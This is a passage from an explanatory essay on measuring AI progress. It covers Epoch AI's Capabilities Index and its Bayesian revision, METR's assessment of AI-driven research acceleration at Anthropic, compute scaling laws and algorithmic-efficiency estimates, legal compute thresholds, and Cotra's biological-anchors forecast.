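The linking model's 88% on the easy test corresponds to +2 on the logistic curve, which at a slope of 0.1 puts the model 20 points above that test. Its 27% on the hard test corresponds to −1, or 10 points below that test, so the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one. The older model, at 50%, is level with the easy test, and the newer model is 10 points above the hard test, so the newer model is 40 points ahead of the older one. The equation also predicts the two missing results: 5% for the older model on the hard test and 98% for the newer model on the easy test.

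The comparison is only as reliable as the linking model's scores. If the linking model's developer had trained it on the hard test's questions and it scored 50% there, the hard test would look 10 points easier. The newer model's lead over the older model would fall from 40 points to 30, although neither had changed.

Real data link models and benchmarks through many scores, so one odd result distorts the estimates less. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores, about five for each number they had to estimate. Their program starts with the same capability for every model, then adjusts all the numbers to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds.

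On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in results, rising to 81% on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. These figures measure the equation's fit to the data used to build it, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would predict new results. Some errors occur because models have different strengths, which a single number can't represent.

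Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest and most demanding benchmarks. If every model scores between 0% and 3% on a test, we know the test is hard but have little evidence of how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty therefore leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. No amount of benchmark data can show which version of the scale is right, so someone has to choose one.

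Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the scale rests on two chosen points, as Celsius does. Fable 5.2 scores 174. Its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is 1.2 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and that ratio would be the same on any version of the scale. The score doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5, because that percentage depends on the values chosen for the two points.

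The same is true of changes in speed, as long as a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

### Advantages over time horizons, and the price

The ECI covers more fields than METR's mostly software-related tasks because it also draws on tests of mathematics, science and common sense. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as Epoch would expect of a model with a general score of 160.

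The ECI also avoids the errors that come from timing humans, because Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own results. Adding a model takes little work, since it needs only four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which other people may have already published, whereas METR has to run each new model on its whole task set.

A drawback of a single index is that its unit, unlike METR's hours, has no everyday meaning. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as a yardstick. By this measure, o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. This helps someone who has used all three models, but Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone could say what a model two jumps beyond GPT-5 would be able to do. By Epoch's rough conversion, five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

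Epoch estimates all the numbers together, so new results can slightly change an old model's score. This doesn't happen with METR's horizons.

Relying on other people's results brings in their biases, since developers may publish only flattering scores. Epoch tries to limit this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, and it reports both whatever the outcome. These steps don't help when developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the gap between them and the best closed models may be larger than the index suggests. Conversely, a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its own field.

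### The Bayesian revision

Until November 2026, Epoch's method produced a single best-fitting set of numbers. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by varying one model's capability score until the fit became 5% worse. These bars show how tightly the data constrain a score, but they don't give the probability that one model is better than another.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the replacement, which Alexander Barry developed with Emilia Álvarez. A Bayesian calculation starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that explain the results better. Epoch's version normally draws 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each of which plausibly explains the benchmark results. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of those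 capability values. The calculation also estimates how noisy each benchmark is.

To compare two models, Epoch can count the sets in which the first is ahead. Bogaart and colleagues, for example, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Checking whether the two models' intervals overlap would be a poor substitute, because many errors affect both models at once. If a benchmark is easier than Epoch thinks, every model that did well on it has too high a score, but their order may still be right.

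The revision changed the scores themselves very little. For models stronger than GPT-4, they moved by about one point on average.

The new intervals leave out some kinds of error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because Epoch fixes their scores by definition, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that developers have inflated their models' scores.

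Epoch's new calculation can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticises the index for depending on this choice. The choice matters because the curve works with odds, which are 999 to 1 at 99.9% but only 99 to 1 at 99%. The problem should grow as more models get full marks on older tests.

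### Two years of scores

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Small gaps in such a table mean little because the scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which overlaps with the interval of 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier.

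Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year. The acceleration may be partly a product of how the index works. If the record had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would have stood at about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored six points higher, which put it about five months ahead of that trend. Bogaart and colleagues note the recent discussion of AI speeding up AI research, but caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

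### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Ho and colleagues proposed using their method to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, such as one caused by AI taking over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to do this for Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

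The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic uses the same method but combines internal and external benchmarks, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It can also score models it hasn't released, several of which appear on METR's graph.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because this is a ratio of two rates, it doesn't depend on the AECI's arbitrary unit.

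Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave speedups anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence that Anthropic has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much.

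### A jump or a faster pace?

Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and larger family of models, scored far above its predecessors, so the capabilities of Anthropic's models may have jumped once and then kept rising at the previous rate.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15. Anthropic should gain about 29 points next year if the pace has really changed, but only about 15 if about 14 of last year's points came from a single jump.

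Models released after Mythos Preview can show whether it was a single jump or the start of faster progress. If it was a single jump, later models should improve at the old speed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that anyone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump (Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Those scores continue the steeper climb, and including them raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

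dprkay accepts that METR's argument counts against a jump alone, but redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old speed also fits well. If the faster growth begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, it is 1.69 times the old speed. The extra points may also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because dprkay suspects that some of the unreleased models are early or alternative versions of public ones. The error bars are too wide to rule out a one-time gain combined with a smaller lasting acceleration.

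METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026) also stresses this point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But dprkay is unsure whether METR means to rule out only a steadily faster increase in compute or also a single large step at Mythos Preview.

### Whether AI is the cause

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

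The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but suspects a more ordinary reason, that it benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. A comment written after METR's assessment appeared (nostalgebraist, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it started training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount, and the best score across the industry isn't rising four times as fast as before. A later benefit to Anthropic would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer.

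Another reason for care is how large an effect AI would need to have. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that more training compute and better methods each contribute half of the growth in capability. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall growth. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

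Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the desired effect, so an effect of two to three times requires work to go four to nine times faster. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that work must speed up around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The figures are close, but Cotra's depends on simple assumptions and the staff's on impressions of their own work.

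### What the redactions hide

Readers can't check METR's reasons for blaming AI, because Anthropic removed them from the public version. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. A table in the assessment lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

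Outsiders can still redraw the AECI graph and try other trend lines. They can also look for the same change in Epoch's independent scores, and nostalgebraist finds it there without using any internal models. But neither test can separate the effect of AI from the effect of better training methods, and the hidden evidence matters most for that question.

Anthropic had already disclosed less publicly than privately about the size of the acceleration. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

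Small differences around two matter because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, it applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The AECI alone can't show whether progress has reached twice the earlier rate, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two.

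## The case for measuring progress by compute

Developers can calculate training compute before a model exists, which they can't do with a time horizon or an ECI score. The unit, the FLOP, means the same today as it did in 2012, and it doesn't depend on which tasks a tester picks. Researchers can also use it to describe a brain's processing, which is the basis of the biological anchors.

In a 2022 guide, Epoch AI gives two further reasons to focus on compute. Data and algorithms, the other ingredients of progress, have no standard unit. Compute may also limit progress more than either of them. Researchers proposed many of today's methods decades ago, but these only became competitive once enough compute was available.

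All this would matter little if capability didn't rise with compute. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws.

### From compute to performance

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, build on it:

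*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from data.

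With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues found, a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.82, of which 1.69 is unavoidable. Making both the model and the dataset 3.2 times as large takes ten times the compute and cuts the avoidable part from 0.13 to 0.09. Another tenfold increase in compute cuts it to 0.065. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining avoidable loss. Developers can use this regularity to predict the loss of a large run from much smaller ones.

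Users care about what a model can do, not its loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. For the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance.

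Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation. Even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Compute is therefore a much better guide to how far the best models have advanced than to which of two ordinary models is better.

### Counting the FLOP

The usual rule of thumb is that training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

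Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would need about 44 days for this at full speed.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *N* should include only the parameters used for each token. The rule covers a single training run, so it leaves out failed runs and smaller experiments.

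For many leading models, outsiders have to guess *N* and *D*, and their guesses can differ widely. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top scorers at the start and end of their data. By the rule of thumb, Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which implies about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> for GPT-4.5. But the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the later model Grok 4, took only about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If Mertens and colleagues overestimated GPT-4.5's compute, they also attributed too much of its performance to compute.

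### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months. If this growth continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

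The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than chip supply for a while if runs get longer or the biggest developers take a larger share of the world's chips.

Longer training runs and a larger share of the world's chips can each raise training compute only so far. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that the top developers may hold a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. A tenfold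 rise in training compute takes 17 months at fivefold annual growth and would take 30 months at 2.5-fold growth.

### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts training compute for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, it doubles effective compute.

If physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Next year's largest run would use four times as many FLOP as this year's, and each would be worth three of this year's. After two years, effective compute would have grown 144-fold.

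Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give a rough version of this calculation for 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold and efficiency about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. The physical compute figure comes from records of training runs. The efficiency figure is a statistical estimate, and they never observed a gain that large between any two models in their data.

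### Three ways to estimate efficiency

The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. By 2019, newer networks could match it with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

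Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the apparent importance of better methods depends on the chosen level of performance. Old methods can reach an easy target with more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. With a hard target, better methods seem to explain almost all of the improvement.

The second method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the scaling law, they replaced the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow exponentially with the release date, then looked for the growth rates that best explained the models' losses. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add. If better methods doubled effective parameters and effective data every 16 months each, effective compute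 would double every eight months. They estimated that it doubled every 8.4 months, or grew about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time.

This approach has trouble separating efficiency from scale, because models gained better methods and more compute at the same time. It also treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Mertens and colleagues found that, on smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Anson Ho, the study's first author, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower because of this second problem.

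The third method starts from capability scores. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that

*C* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute and *b* represents the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models. Meta trained each family with one recipe in several sizes, so differences within a family should come mostly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e<sup>1.77</sup> is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

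A small change in *k* changes the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold. If extra compute seems to help less, the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a similar comparison within model families, but with time horizons instead of capability scores, and estimates about 3.5-fold a year.

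### Do the gains depend on scale?

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older design, but the measured saving from the combined improvements was 7.9-fold.

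Unlike the other changes, the transformer saved more compute at higher levels of performance. This design, used in nearly all current language models, replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for early transformers.

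Training smaller models on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, produced another gain that also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this gain at 3.7-fold, and all the other changes they counted at only 2.6-fold combined. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

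If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention comes from using two old inventions at ever larger scales. Slower growth in compute would then slow efficiency gains too, and developers with little compute would gain far less. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total efficiency gain might be only about 20-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the growth rate of efficiency depends on which older method serves as the reference. In a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale. The same models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

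Ho points out a serious weakness in the evidence. The LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so applying the result to 2023 models means extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better training data.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. With 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. These gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains partly overlapped, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

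| Study | Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability scores | 6× (range 1–50×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to frontier scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
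| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |

Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the study's first period, centred on spring 2023, and its last, centred on late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year.

Many of the central estimates lie between twofold and fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three such figures, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. One of the three measures the compute needed to train a model and another is based on the falling price of running one, so the figures don't confirm each other despite being similar.

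Attempts to combine the evidence still disagree. Ho's best guess, which includes training after the initial stage on text, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates to get 2.5-fold, with half the weight on running costs. Tadepalli asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or researchers, and finds that the rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all other inputs combined. Forecasters have already made large errors by assuming that efficiency would grow slowly.

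Efficiency at the frontier has very probably grown severalfold a year. The evidence isn't strong enough to give a more exact figure, and over five years, tenfold annual growth would multiply efficiency by about 1,000 times as much as 2.5-fold growth.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can change the threshold and can also apply these duties to a model below it. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in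 August 2026.

The American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the number in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

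Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American one. Grok 4 is above both.

Compute suits lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training begins, while there is still time to prepare safety tests. A compute threshold also exempts small companies, which can't afford such large runs, and it requires no agreement on a benchmark. The threshold only has to pick out models worth a closer look, so it can be useful without showing that a model is dangerous.

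A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. As compute gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. As efficiency improves, models below it become more capable. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model two years later with about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Both laws therefore allow for change. The Commission can update its threshold, and a California agency must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

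### Reasoning models

Many published compute figures cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later stages.

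GPT-4.5 shows how misleading pretraining compute can be. OpenAI scaled up pretraining for it, but many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Ranking by pretraining compute would place it above the small reasoning model o1-mini, but it scores lower on Ho, Denain and colleagues' original scale, at 2.09 to o1-mini's 2.16.

Supporters of compute can reply that reinforcement learning also uses FLOP, so a proper total should include it, as California's does. The 6*ND* rule isn't enough for this, because generating attempts also uses compute, and the model may never learn from some of them. Ho says that developers have released too little data on the stages after pretraining for anyone to estimate a reliable trend, so the present growth figures may miss a large and growing part of training compute. Pretraining also still matters, since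 SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems there and can scale it up again.

Compute used at run time is harder to account for, because it can improve a model's answers without changing its training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. Run-time compute is also measured in FLOP, at roughly 2 × *N* for each token, so a tester can report it next to training compute. But the two can't simply be added, because training happens once and benefits every later answer, while run-time compute helps only with the question at hand. A legal threshold based on training compute also doesn't account for how much run-time compute a user will later use.

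### Small models with large teachers

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The implied 33-fold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train BERT.

Small models have become much more efficient. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers. Including small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. That is far more than the 7.5-fold shared improvement, and distillation may be one reason.

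This is a strong objection to using compute as a measure of, or legal test for, what a particular model can do, but a weaker one to using compute to track the frontier. A small model can copy a capability with little compute, but Ho points out that distillation doesn't let a developer go beyond what its largest runs can reach. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the extra compute behind them could distort the relationship between capability and the compute of the final training run.

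### Better data

Training on a token of spam adds as much to a FLOP count as training on a token from a good textbook. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, though Millidge sees signs that new designs and training methods have begun to contribute more. Patel and Han's experiment supports the main claim at small scales. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues can't test it because their formula doesn't distinguish cleaner data from a method that learns more from each token.

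The distinction may not matter for measuring past progress. If better data lets a developer reach the same performance with a third of the compute, effective compute has tripled. But the distinction matters a good deal for forecasts. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same store of web pages, and developers can't keep improving a fixed store indefinitely by filtering it. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from almost all of the data.

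A dataset can also be better for only some purposes. A varied collection called the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse in the experiment than a much smaller set of web pages. Patel and Han think this is because their tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been different on programming tasks.

### A multiplier that depends on tests

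Unlike physical compute, effective compute depends on benchmarks. To estimate efficiency, researchers need a test to determine that two models perform equally well. If developers tune their models to a benchmark, the models reach a given score with less compute and efficiency appears to rise, even if they are no better at anything else. Effective compute therefore can't independently confirm a trend in the ECI when its efficiency multiplier comes from the same scores.

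One remedy is to report physical compute and efficiency separately, so that readers can see how much of the growth was counted and how much was inferred. Controlled experiments also help because researchers can change the method while keeping the data and the test fixed, but the results apply only to the scale and tests used. A growth rate for effective compute means little without the test, the amount of compute and the older method used in the comparison.

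## The case for biological anchors

Forecasters can use a trend in training compute to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if they can estimate how much compute it needs. The human brain is the only existing example of that level of ability, so forecasters have compared computers with brains for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation the retina does and scaled the figure up to the whole brain, getting about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to match this by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and expected human-level machines by 2029.

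Moravec and Kurzweil compared speeds, but a computer as fast as a brain still needs a trained model to run.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much compute. Cotra calls a model transformative if it could raise economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. The report never got beyond a draft in four online documents, but it shaped many people's expectations. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, mention a survey in which people deferred to Cotra's report on the timing of transformative AI more often than to any other source except their own view.

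### The computation in a brain

Brains don't perform floating-point operations, so any estimate of their computing power in FLOP/s depends on what counts as equivalent. Cotra relied on a study by Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, for a total of 10<sup>13</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. It is harder to estimate how many FLOP it takes to reproduce what one signal does. Rohin Shah's summary of the report, in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), gives Cotra's resulting range for the brain as 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, with a median of 10<sup>15</sup> and a long tail of higher values.

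Cotra then estimated how much computation a model built with 2020 methods would need compared with the brain. Human-made machines tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but the brain also evolved to do many tasks that an office assistant never faces, which Cotra guessed was worth a factor of ten in the model's favour. Cotra settled on ten times the brain's computation, or 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. The unit allows for models that run faster than people. As Epoch AI explains, a model that uses 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 1,000 times as fast uses the same amount of computation per subjective second as the brain.

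Neural networks usually perform between one and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A model that processes 0.1 to 10 inputs a second therefore needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> parameters to reach 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. Cotra's median estimate was 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, about 700 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B has.

### Effective horizon length

A model that size needs a huge number of training examples, and the compute needed for each depends on how long the model has to run before it gets useful feedback. A language model gets feedback on each predicted word immediately, by comparison with the real one. A model that is learning to run a company might act for months before anyone could tell whether a change in its behaviour had helped. The effective horizon length, which Cotra measures in subjective seconds, is the amount of data a model must process before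 it is clear whether a change made it better or worse. It differs from METR's time horizon because it concerns feedback during training.

The horizon enters the formula for training compute directly:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

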